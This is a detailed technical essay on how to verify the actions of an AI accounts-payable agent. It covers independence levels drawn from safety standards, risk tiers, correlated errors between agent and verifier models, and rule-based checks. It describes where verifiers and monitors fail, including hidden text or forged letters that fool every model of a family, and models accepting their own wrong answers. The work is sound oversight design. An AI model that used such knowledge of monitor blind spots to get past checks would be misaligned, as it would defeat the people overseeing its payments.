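IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and a higher level means that the function has to be more dependable. The required independence of the assessor rises with the level. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from a vendor of these systems, quotes the minimum levels in the 2010 edition:

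| Safety integrity level | Least independent assessor allowed | Preferable |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | |

Sammarco and Fries's recommendations, adapted from the 1998 edition, match this for SIL 1 to 3. They do not use SIL 4. At SIL 3, they specifically advise against relying on a single independent person.

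An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company. Sammarco and Fries define their equivalent, a third party, to include a division or subsidiary of the same company if its management and resources are separate. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* cites a note in the standard to the same effect, and adds that some companies may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. But on the scale Ghanem and Al-Bander use for control of the verifier, an in-house unit does not qualify for a 2, however separate it is.

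Where the standard leaves a choice, the level of independence depends on how much is unknown. Sammarco and Fries list greater complexity, new technology, a new design and a lack of service history among the factors that can help determine it.

In their scheme, risk also determines how much the assessor examines and how often. An assessor looks for a hazard analysis at every level, but for unit tests and an independent validator only at SIL 3. Follow-up assessments have no recommended schedule at SIL 1, but are highly recommended every year at SIL 2 and every six months at SIL 3.

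Not every standard requires more independence as risk rises. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries, is more relaxed, according to ABB, another supplier of industrial control systems. Its independence requirements do not depend on the consequences of failure or the SIL.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, requires an independent reviewer for its safety reviews, as the automotive site 42how explains, and grades that independence from I0 to I3. This scale is unrelated to Koch's, which has similar labels, so a contract that requires "I3" must name the scheme. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, lists objectives for each software level and requires independence for more of them as the level rises.

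### What carries over to agents

These standards mostly assess a design, while a verifier for an agent has to judge one action after another. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), industry guidance from the 61508 Association, distinguishes verification from functional safety assessment. In IEC 61508, verification demonstrates that the output of each project phase meets the requirements for that phase. The SIL table applies to the functional safety assessment, which judges more broadly whether the whole system provides the safety it should and whether the requirements themselves are complete and sufficient.

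Such an assessment is slow and infrequent. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course chapter by Lundteigen, describes five stages at which one can take place under IEC 61511. Only one is mandatory before start-up, and during operation the assessment is repeated, for example every five years. One or two people typically spend a few days preparing and another day or two on the visit, and spot-check the main documents. If the accounts-payable company spent even one working day on each of its 200 high and critical actions, it would need about ten full-time staff.

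Occasional assessment suits a shutdown system because the system does the same thing every time the pressure passes the limit. An agent reads different emails and invoices every day, and one of them may contain an instruction from a fraudster. Approving the agent's design therefore gives much less assurance about what it will do next.

The general principle of requiring more independence when the possible harm is greater or the arrangement is new still applies to agents. The company can also use a design assessment for its original purpose, by having an outsider assess the verification arrangement before first use and every year after. The outsider would also examine the tier rules, since even a verifier that works perfectly can't check an action that never reaches it.

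The SIL table does not carry over to AI verifiers because its levels describe separation between people. An "independent department" could use the agent's own model as its checker and still satisfy the wording. A clause requiring "SIL 3 independence" for payment checks would sound rigorous but still allow this.

### What the proposals for agents require

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade control of the verifier (P), shared components (S) and evidence (E), and suggest minimum grades for three tiers. These are (1, 1, 1) for low risk, (2, 2, 2) for high risk and (3, 2, 3) for safety-critical use. The high-risk minimum requires an outside firm, a verifier with a different model family, vendor and tools, and records that would show later tampering.

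These minimums were designed for audits and fit single actions awkwardly. With 180 high-risk payments a month, the company would need an outside firm to check eight or nine of them every working day. The safety-critical minimum requires a body that a third party, such as a regulator or an insurer, appoints and pays, and few companies could find one to check a supplier's new bank account.

Koch bases the minimum class for each critical claim on an organisation's risk profile and the rules of its field, and gives no table of tiers. For example, a payment of 150,000 euros to a builder rests on the claims that the amount matches the contract, the account belongs to the builder and the builder has done the work. A program can compare the amounts, but somebody who doesn't depend on the agent's files has to confirm the work.

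AWS publishes two versions of its risk tiers, which differ on how to handle small changes. In the three-tier version, low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run with an operator aware of them, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. The other version, on a separate page, lets only read-only operations run on their own and requires one reviewer even for low-risk writes. All 20,000 of this company's monthly actions change something, so they would all need a reviewer under that version. AWS warns on the same page that sending everything to people produces rubber-stamp approvals, so the three-tier version suits this company better.

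*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a payment system for agents that sets tiers mainly by value. Below 10 dollars, the system relies on the agent's authorisation and a simple receipt. Between 10 and 1,000 dollars, it holds the money in escrow until it has cryptographic proof of the task, including a notary's record of what passed between the agent and the websites it used. Above 1,000 dollars, or for sensitive assets, it requires several notaries, or additional proof from secure hardware that the agent ran in isolation. It also waits longer before treating the payment as final.

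The extra witnesses make it harder to fake the record of what the agent did, but they don't show that the payment was right. Five notaries could confirm that the agent received an email with new bank details even if a fraudster sent it. The AWS tiers set how strict the approval must be but don't limit what the reviewer may have in common with the agent. A company could meet the top tier of either scheme and still have a verifier that repeats the agent's mistakes.

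### Where the minimum triples put cases in the wrong order

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested their own thresholds in their model and found that some arrangements that fail the high-risk minimum do better than one that just meets it. An in-house team with fully separate components and the strongest evidence, (1, 3, 3), fails because its P is 1. But in the model's worst case across four kinds of fault, it catches and reports 51.6% of the errors the agent missed, compared with 45.8% for an arrangement that exactly meets the minimum, (2, 2, 2).

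The safety-critical tier has the same problem. Its minimum, (3, 2, 3), scores 50.9%, while (2, 3, 2) fails that minimum on two axes but scores 77.3%. This happens because a fixed threshold doesn't let strength on one axis make up for weakness on another, even where it would under the model.

These percentages and their order depend on assumed parameters. Under the paper's more cautious reading, in which S = 3 does no better than S = 2 on the hardest faults, (1, 3, 3) falls to 30.6%. The high-risk minimum stays at 45.8%, so the thresholds would then put these two cases in the right order.

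Nobody can therefore tell from the model which of the two arrangements is better in practice. Ghanem and Al-Bander call their minimums placeholders and say proper thresholds should come from planting faults in real systems and measuring what each arrangement catches. Until that is done, a company can use the triples as a list of things to ask about, but failing one does not prove an arrangement is worse.

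### What the law requires

The EU AI Act doesn't settle an action's risk tier, because it classifies AI systems, not their individual actions. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, or because it is part of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as machinery. An agent that helps choose job candidates could therefore be high-risk even when it is only booking an interview room. But an agent that only pays suppliers probably falls outside both lists, even when it changes the account that receives a million euros a year.

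The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in June 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Act requires an outside body to assess some high-risk systems, while others need only an internal assessment. This is one way of setting independence by risk, but it applies to the system as a whole and does not restrict which components the assessor shares with it.

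None of the other rules and official guidance that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe sets a minimum level of independence for single agent actions. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that certify the management of AI, covers the certifier's impartiality but not shared components. New York City's law on hiring tools has required independent bias audits since 2023, but it defines independence only by who the auditor is. The British government's risk toolkit of September 2026 recommends testing by people independent of the AI project team without specifying how independent they should be.

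The review is not exhaustive, and regulators may set stricter rules for a bank or a hospital. For ordinary accounts payable, the company will most likely have to set its own minimum levels of independence and be able to defend them.

### The tiers for the accounts-payable agent

The completed table departs from Ghanem and Al-Bander's high-risk minimum by accepting an in-house team for high-tier payments, which gives (1, 2, 2). This combination scores about 31% in their model, which assumes that an in-house team reports only 60% of the errors it catches. That assumption makes sense for an audit, where somebody can bury a finding. Here, the accounts software holds each payment until the verifier records a pass, so an error that the verifier catches stops the payment even if nobody reports it. If every caught error counted, the score would be about 51%. The catch rate is also an assumption,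 and the real figure would be lower because the controller can overrule a fail. Still, the argument is good enough to justify reserving the outside firm for the yearly assessment.

The floor for a critical action depends on the claim being checked. The sample clause reaches Koch's I3, which is enough for the claim that the agent copied the new account number correctly. For the claim that the supplier asked for the change, the company also requires a qualified member of the controller's team to call the supplier and judge the answer. This raises that claim to I4 and, because a person does the check, its S grade to 3.

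Low and medium actions have the same floor but differ in how many the verifier checks, and when. The verifier checks every medium action before the action takes effect. For low actions, it checks a random sample of 300 a month afterwards. If 1% of low actions were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The verifier also checks whether each sampled action belonged in the low tier, because only this check would reveal a mistake in the tier rules between yearly assessments.

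The monthly counts sort payments by type and amount alone. The running totals and the other steps will move some payments to a higher tier, so the company should plan for more than 180 high-tier checks.

| Tier and monthly number | Actions | What the verifier checks | Koch's class | P, S, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 19,000 | Payments under 1,000 euros; record updates that are easy to undo | A random 300 a month, afterwards | I2 | 1, 1, 1 |
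| Medium: 800 | Payments from 1,000 up to 10,000 euros; messages to many suppliers | Every action, before it takes effect | I2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| High: 180 | Payments of 10,000 to 100,000 euros; smaller ones that take the recipient's 30-day total to 10,000 or more; smaller ones to a new account; any unlisted type of action | Every action, before it takes effect | I3 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Critical: 20 | Payments above 100,000 euros; payments that take the 30-day total above 100,000; all changes to bank details | Every action, before it takes effect, claim by claim | I3; I4 for claims that the supplier requested a change or did the work | 1, 2, 2; 1, 3, 2 for the I4 claims |

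## Using a second AI model as the verifier

The accounts-payable company requires any AI verifier in its high and critical tiers to come from a different model family and vendor than the agent. In the two lower tiers, it accepts another version of the agent's own model. A second vendor means another contract, more connectors to maintain and another supplier who sees the invoices. Whether the requirement is worth the extra work and exposure depends on how often the second model misses the errors that the agent missed. Researchers have measured that overlap several times since 2025, nearly always on benchmark questions rather than on agents at work.

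### How often both miss the same error

If the agent and the verifier each got 100 of the same 1,000 cases wrong, and their errors were unrelated, the verifier would miss about 10 of the agent's 100 errors. If they always erred on the same cases, it would miss all 100.

A verifier of that second kind can even do harm. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis by Taiko Toeda, who found that if a second check misses the same errors as the first and also blocks some correct work, the error rate among released items rises. If the verifier here stopped 50 correct payments, 100 of the remaining 950 would be wrong, which is 10.5% instead of 10%.

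Real pairs of models fall somewhere in between. For any pair, the chance of a shared miss (an error that the agent makes and the verifier fails to catch) is

chance that both miss = pA pB + ρ √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB)).

pA is the agent's error rate, pB is the verifier's, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. A ρ of 0 means the errors are unrelated. With equal error rates, a ρ of 1 means they fall on exactly the same cases. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from whatever the agent and verifier have in common.

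Ghanem and Al-Bander use a ρ of about 0.44. With error rates of 10%, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09 = 0.0496, or about 50 shared misses in 1,000 cases. The verifier therefore catches half of the agent's errors, when a company that assumed independence would have expected nine in ten. (Some text copies of the paper have lost the square root, which would give about 14 shared misses here instead of 50.)

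Making the verifier more accurate can reduce shared misses more than making it less similar to the agent. If the verifier's error rate falls from 10% to 5% while ρ stays at 0.44, shared misses drop from 50 to 34. If ρ falls to 0.34 and the error rate stays at 10%, they drop only to 41.

A company should not copy 0.44 into its own calculations, because the meaning of ρ changes with the error rates. If the agent errs on 10 cases in 1,000 and the verifier errs on 100, a ρ of 0.30 means that the verifier misses nearly all of the agent's errors, and a ρ of 0.44 is mathematically impossible. It is safer to ask a vendor what share of the agent's actual errors the verifier let through.

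### Nine judges with about two votes

The 0.44 comes from an experiment on AI judges, which are models that grade or label text in place of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

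If n verifiers have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their combined vote is about as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent verifiers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli measured an average correlation (ρ) of 0.391 between judges, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Ghanem and Al-Bander got their 0.44 by working backwards from "nine judges, two votes". Kohli measured 0.440 directly on a second task, choosing the better of two answers.

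The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, about the same as its best single judge (71.8%), and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

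Some of this is due to the sentence pairs themselves, which people also disagree about. Kohli included many that people find ambiguous. But by a rough estimate, ten human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same datasets, about twice as many as the models.

A payment check also differs from a vote, because the company can hold a payment when any one verifier objects. Kohli's totals give a rough idea of how that rule would perform. The average judge was wrong on about 325 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. So for about 84% of an average judge's errors, at least one of the other eight had the right answer. But all nine were right on only 290 items, so at least one of the others was wrong on 57% of the items an average judge got right. At these rates, a company using this rule would catch most errors but also hold more than half of its good payments.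 Routine invoices are much easier to judge than these sentence pairs, so it would hold fewer good payments in practice, but each extra verifier would still add false alarms as well as catch more errors.

### Twenty-seven programs and a disputed floor

Engineers met the same problem with human programmers. In the 1980s, some hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions together and taking a vote on the output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such versions fail independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that 27 versions, written separately from one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

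The versions shared no code. Eckhardt and Lee explained such shared errors in 1985 by showing that some inputs are harder than others for everyone, and Littlewood and Miller later extended the explanation. For example, two clerks who have never met will both tend to make mistakes on an invoice with a credit note in another currency. AI models share errors for this reason too, and also because they may have training data, a base model or tools in common.

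These two sources lead to different predictions about adding more verifiers. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a common-cause model from reliability engineering. In this model, a fraction γ (gamma) of cases defeats every checker that has the shared component. On all other cases, each checker misses independently with probability q. The chance that k checkers all miss is then

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but γ stays the same, so the total never falls below γ. With a 10% error rate and a ρ of about 0.44, γ is 4.6%. Out of 1,000 cases, about 46 would get past any number of such verifiers.

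Toeda objected that the correlation between pairs of checkers cannot show where the floor is, or whether there is one. He described a model in which no case defeats everyone for certain and difficulty simply varies from case to case. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and give figures for both models, which agree exactly for one and two checkers:

| Checkers, counting the agent | Cases in 1,000 that all miss: common cause | Cases in 1,000 that all miss: varying difficulty |
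|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 49 | 49 |
| 3 | 47 | 32 |
| 9 | 46 | 9 |

If a company already has one verifier, adding seven more would remove almost none of the remaining misses under the first model, but four-fifths of them under the second. Given the pairwise figures, the floor is therefore at most 4.6% and could be zero.

Kohli's panel of nine judges is large enough for a rough test of the two models. Fitted to the panel's average error rate and correlation, the common-cause model predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 158 of the 1,000 items, and the varying-difficulty model predicts about 48. The actual number was 51. All nine judges were right on 290 items, compared with 116 predicted by the common-cause model and 288 by the varying-difficulty model. This is an approximate fit to one benchmark and doesn't rule out a small floor, but it is evidence against a high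 floor for honest errors.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested were marked wrong on 160 of some 12,000 exam questions, or about 1.3%. That figure overstates how often all the models were wrong, because in at least some of these cases the test was flawed and the models were right. A flawed standard can also make wrong answers look right. If the payment policy that a company's verifiers check against is out of date, they will all pass a payment that the new policy forbids, and changing the models won't help.

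For accounts payable, the two models seem to suit different kinds of error. Overlooking a credit note is a matter of difficulty, and another reviewer has a fair chance of spotting the note, even one from the agent's model family. Hidden text that fools every copy of a model is Ghanem and Al-Bander's example of a fault that would produce a real floor. Adding same-family verifiers is least likely to help against an attacker, who can test the text on that model beforehand.

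They claim that a single verifier from another family beats any number of verifiers from the agent's own family, but this assumes an ideal verifier whose errors are unrelated to the agent's. Such a verifier would leave 10 shared misses in 1,000, while by their own figures a verifier from another vendor leaves 49. The other vendor's verifier is still better if, as they assume for identical models, same-family copies share 90% of their misses, but nobody has measured that share for agents.

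### How much a different family reduces shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question, covering more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

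Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. It may therefore be hard to find a verifier that is both strong and different from the agent, since the strongest models may also be the most alike.

Comparing vendors is not enough to establish that a verifier is independent of the agent, because models from different companies can make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

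Two panels allow a direct comparison between pairs of judges from the same model family and pairs from different families, but they differ on the size of the gap. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.389 across families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, found a much wider gap, with correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The 21 configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes.

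If the agent and the verifier each have a 10% error rate, using a verifier from a different model family would cut their shared misses in 1,000 cases from 49 to 45 on Kohli's figures and from 58 to 41 on those of *SynthAVE*. The benefit ranges from slight to substantial depending on the task, but both results are still far above the 10 shared misses expected if the errors were independent.

### Whether models go easy on their own errors

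The correlations above come from models that answered the same questions separately. A verifier normally sees the agent's answer first and may be more likely to accept an answer that resembles what it would have written.

A model's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure, because those answers may simply be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) examined 9,312 judgments in which models from four open-weight families chose between pairs of answers. One common measure of favouritism mostly tracked answer quality, so the study compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. All four families still favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Answer order was a bigger problem, as swapping the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs.

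A verifier has to catch errors such as a wrong payment, which is a different task from choosing between two texts. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that task in *Verification Mirage*. They had six small models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model in a fresh context whether a given answer was correct. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

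In a further test, each model judged wrong answers from all six models without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

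Even with the proposed answer hidden, models that worked out the question again repeated the original error or made a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. More specific questions did better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify the smallest visible detail that would separate the proposed answer from a rival, then look for that detail alone, with both answers hidden. In an early test, this caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. For an invoice, "Is there a credit note dated after 1 March?" is a better question than "Is this payment correct?".

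Medical images are an unusually hard case. The same researchers found that five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images. But work on text is consistent with their main result. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) paired solvers and verifiers from 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often an answer was right once the verifier had accepted it. Verifiers from other model families improved accuracy the most, and models that checked their own work improved it the least. The more a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

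Lu and colleagues also found that extra training in reasoning made models better at checking answers from other model families and worse at checking their own. They suspect this is because such models already check their work as they go. The stronger of the two reasoning families they studied did so in 96% of its outputs, which leaves little for the same model to find in a second check. All verifiers were more useful on logic and mathematics than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. A model should therefore be more useful for checking an invoice's arithmetic than for judging whether a consultant's day rate is normal for the trade.

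A model can miss its own errors because they are hard to spot, not only because it favours its own work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both did worst at spotting errors in Gemini's solutions, so some of those errors were probably just hard to see. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest verifier of the three, could not identify errors in the stronger models' work, even though a different company made it.

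### Sion and April's experiment

The most direct test on agents seems to favor using the same model instead, because Sion and April got their best results from a fresh-context verifier that ran on the builder's own model. Both the builder and that verifier used Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other verifier also had a fresh context but used GPT-5.5, from a different provider. Each verifier wrote one set of tests from the specification alone and a second after seeing the code.

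Each of the 46 seeded faults was a small edit that made a correct reference program break the specification while still passing the basic tests. Sion and April wrote one of the three services and its 14 faults, and had models from other companies write the other two, with 17 and 15 faults. They ran every service five times. Before starting, they registered two hypotheses. The first was that the fresh-context verifier on the builder's model would detect more faults than the builder's own tests. The second was that changing the verifier's provider would make a difference, in either direction.

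| Tests written by | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Fresh context, same model | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Fresh context, other provider | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

Compared with the builder's tests, the same-model verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on 1 and equally well on 34 (p = 0.006, after correction for testing two hypotheses). The gain did not depend on the faults that Sion and April had written, because on the other two services the verifier did better on 7 faults and worse on none. All 7 were in room booking. On equipment loans, the builder's tests and the verifier's tests detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, which left only one fault on which the verifier could have done better.

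The verifier from the other provider did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. It also asked fewer questions. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents specification. In most runs, the same-model verifier asked about two of them, including whether an empty payment key was valid. The other verifier never asked about either.

A bug in the test harness affected these figures. The harness ran every test without its inputs, so any test that needed inputs failed on every program, including the correct reference. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had discarded as invalid. They found the bug because the builder rejected some of the complaints and explained why the tests were crashing. Rescoring the same tests with their inputs did not change the conclusions. After rescoring, the builder's tests caught 196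 of 230 faults (46 faults in each of five runs), the same-model verifier's tests caught 221, and the other verifier's tests caught 200.

The better verifier also raised more false alarms. Every program the builder finished was correct, so every block was a mistake. With the defect in place, the same-model verifier blocked 14 of the 15 programs and the other provider's verifier blocked 4. After the repair, they blocked 8 and 0. Only 0.7% of the same-model verifier's tests were genuinely wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release when the gate requires every test to pass. After Sion and April set aside the invalid tests, two blocks remained, both because the verifier required a detail of password handling that the specification left open. An accounts-payable verifier could make the same mistake by failing every invoice without a purchase-order number when company policy doesn't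 require one.

### Whether this contradicts the case for different models

The experiment used only one model from each provider, so it cannot separate the effect of using a different model family from GPT-5.5's ability to write tests. The two verifiers also used different numbers of tokens (the pieces of text that models process), with a median per run of about 126,000 for the same-model verifier and about 70,000 for the other.

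More importantly, the experiment did not measure shared misses, because the builder's programs contained no mistakes for a related model to repeat. The seeded faults came from outside, and the tests measured how thoroughly each side had covered the specification, which a fresh context improved. Jin and colleagues tested cases where the agent itself was wrong. In their experiment, giving the verifier a fresh context and hiding the author from it were not enough.

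*VeriHarness* (2026) gives a plausible explanation of why a second check by the same model can still work. The verifier can focus on one claim, look up a source the agent never opened, and follow a checklist that people wrote from earlier failures. The verifier does have to do something the agent did not, so a fresh copy that only rereads the same invoice with the same question gets little of the benefit.

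Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, varied both the context and the model, planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could have been chance, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from a third company scored no higher than Opus 4.6 did when reviewing its own work.

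Song's data should be treated with caution. The same-model reviews have no raw output behind them, and he excluded one run because he could not confirm that its findings were unedited. The headline comparison is also among the more favourable available. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and same-model pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Reviewer models from other companies also raised some false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. A rough keyword count attributed 187 of 1,995 false findings to such gaps, and most of those claimed that a feature or tool did not exist.

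The experiments are consistent with fresh context, capability and model family having separate effects. A verifier with fresh context does not start from the agent's conclusions, so it can look where the agent did not. A more capable verifier makes fewer errors. Using a different model family makes the verifier's errors less correlated with the agent's, by an amount that varies with the task. The shared-miss formula allows the effects of capability and model family to be compared on one scale. *SynthAVE* measured the correlations below. The error rates are assumptions, with the agent's fixed at 10%.

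| Verifier | Its error rate | ρ | Agent errors it misses, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally strong | 10% | 0.53 | 58 |
| Different family, weaker | 15% | 0.34 | 51 |
| Different family, equally strong | 10% | 0.34 | 41 |
| Same family, stronger | 5% | 0.53 | 40 |
| Different family, stronger | 5% | 0.34 | 27 |

A stronger verifier from the agent's own model family does better here than a weaker one from another family. This is one way a result like Sion and April's could arise without conflicting with the other studies. If the two verifiers are equally capable, the one from another family does better. Replacing a strong same-family verifier with a cheap, weaker model from another vendor, just to meet an independence requirement, could easily make the check worse.

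### What to choose at each tier

Another version of the agent's own model is good enough to verify the 300 low-tier actions that the company samples each month, provided that it starts in a fresh context and fetches the invoice, order and credit notes itself. The likely errors at this level are slips and omissions, which a fresh check is good at finding, and each one costs less than 1,000 euros. If the vendor sells two suitable versions, the company should use the stronger one as the verifier.

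A verifier from the agent's own model family also meets the minimum requirement for the 800 medium-tier actions. But the high tier requires a verifier from another family, so the company will already be paying for one, and 800 extra checks a month would cost little. It makes sense to use that verifier for the medium tier too if it catches at least as many errors on the company's own invoices as the same-family verifier does. If it catches fewer, the company should use the same-family verifier for these actions.

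High-tier payments need a verifier from a different model family than the agent's, mainly because of fraud. A payment of 50,000 euros is large enough to attract attackers, and text that has already fooled the agent is a greater threat to models from the same family than the accidental errors in most of these experiments. The verifier should also be at least as capable as the agent at this work. With only 180 payments a month, the company can add a fresh-context review by a model from the agent's own family and hold the payment for a person if either model objects. Song's results for mixed pairs suggest that two such models would catch more errors than one alone. If each model wrongly objected to 5% of good payments, people would have a manageable load of up to 18 false alarms a month. A third and fourth model would add more false alarms, and nobody yet knows how many more errors they would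 catch.

When an agent changes a supplier's bank details, which is a critical action, a second AI model can confirm that the agent copied the new account number correctly, although a fixed rule is often cheaper to run. The model cannot establish that the supplier asked for the change. Even three models from different vendors might all approve it after reading the same forged letter, so the financial controller's team still has to call the supplier.

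## Using fixed rules or people as the verifier

Fixed-rule programs and people are not AI models, so hidden text written to fool a language model has no effect on them. They still miss errors, each for different reasons, and a company needs to know those reasons to choose between them or combine them.

### Matching the order, the receipt and the invoice

The standard rule in accounts payable is the three-way match. Before a payment goes out, a program compares the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy, and at what price), the goods receipt (what the warehouse recorded on delivery) and the invoice. Suppose the company orders 100 chairs at 90 euros each, the warehouse counts 96, and the supplier bills for 100. The invoice price matches the order, but the supplier has billed for four more chairs than the warehouse received, an overcharge of 360 euros, so the program holds the payment.

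The match is only as independent of the agent as the documents it compares. If the agent fills in the goods receipts from suppliers' delivery emails, the program is checking the agent's reading of the invoice against the agent's reading of an email. The rule should therefore accept a receipt only if warehouse staff entered it under an account the agent cannot use.

Fixed rules can still depend on an AI model to read the invoice. Many invoices arrive as scans, which have to be turned into fields before a rule can compare them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured what happens when fixed rules depend on a model's labels. A language model labelled 120 software tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting files, and fixed rules then blocked a given category. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools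 in the blocked category and stopped 4% of the others. The rules worked as written, but some of the labels were wrong. Yan had deliberately chosen many ambiguous tools, so error rates should be lower for clean invoices. Still, a rule that gets its amounts from the agent's own document reader will repeat that reader's mistakes.

Rules can be wrong too. Suppose the payment policy requires amounts to match but doesn't mention currency. An order for 9,000 euros and an invoice for 9,000 pounds will then pass, and an agent that follows the same policy will also miss the error. A program repeats this mistake in every such case, which makes it easier to find in testing than a clerk's occasional lapse, but also lets a fraudster who discovers the gap exploit it repeatedly. Tolerances can be exploited in the same way. If the company ignores differences of up to 2% to avoid disputes over small amounts,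 a supplier that bills 500,000 euros a year can overcharge by 10,000 without triggering a hold.

Finally, a rule checks only what it was written to check. The agent that overlooked a 1,500-euro credit note would still have its 14,200-euro payment approved by a three-way match, because a credit note is not one of the three documents compared. The match also doesn't check the bank account that will receive the money.

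### VerAct and other rule-based verifiers for agents

Rules can check each step of an agent's work as well as the final payment. In Nguyen's *VerAct*, a language model proposes each action and a symbolic program verifies it by applying logic and arithmetic to written constraints. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, this arrangement succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. Guardrails based on code generation succeeded 15.4% of the time.

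Nguyen also had language models do the verifying. Performance fell by 41%, through confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). These models were verifying their own actions, so the result is further evidence against self-checks, but we can't infer much from it about a separate model from another vendor. The abstract doesn't explain what the 41% is measured against, so the figure shouldn't be used in calculations.

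Nguyen wants to prevent agents from exceeding a medication limit, breaching a financial threshold or ignoring an operational prerequisite. These restrictions translate easily into accounts payable rules, such as "total payments must not exceed the contract ceiling" and "no payment before a goods receipt". A program can check both rules against recorded facts. But the accounts software has no record of whether a supplier really asked to be paid into a new bank account, so a program cannot check that until somebody finds out and records the answer.

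"No violations" means only that the agent broke none of the written constraints. An agent that made no payments would also have no violations, so the success rate matters too. Here, about one in five episodes did not succeed.

*Soteria* (2026) checks the agent's whole plan in advance. It turns the plan and the policy into logical conditions and passes them to Dafny, an automated program verifier. For each tool or sub-plan that a plan calls, the proof relies on a contract, which states what must be true before the call and what will be true after it. The proof is therefore reliable only if the contracts are accurate. If a payment tool's contract specifies one payment per call, but the real tool sends a second payment after a time-out, a plan can pass the check and still pay the supplier twice.

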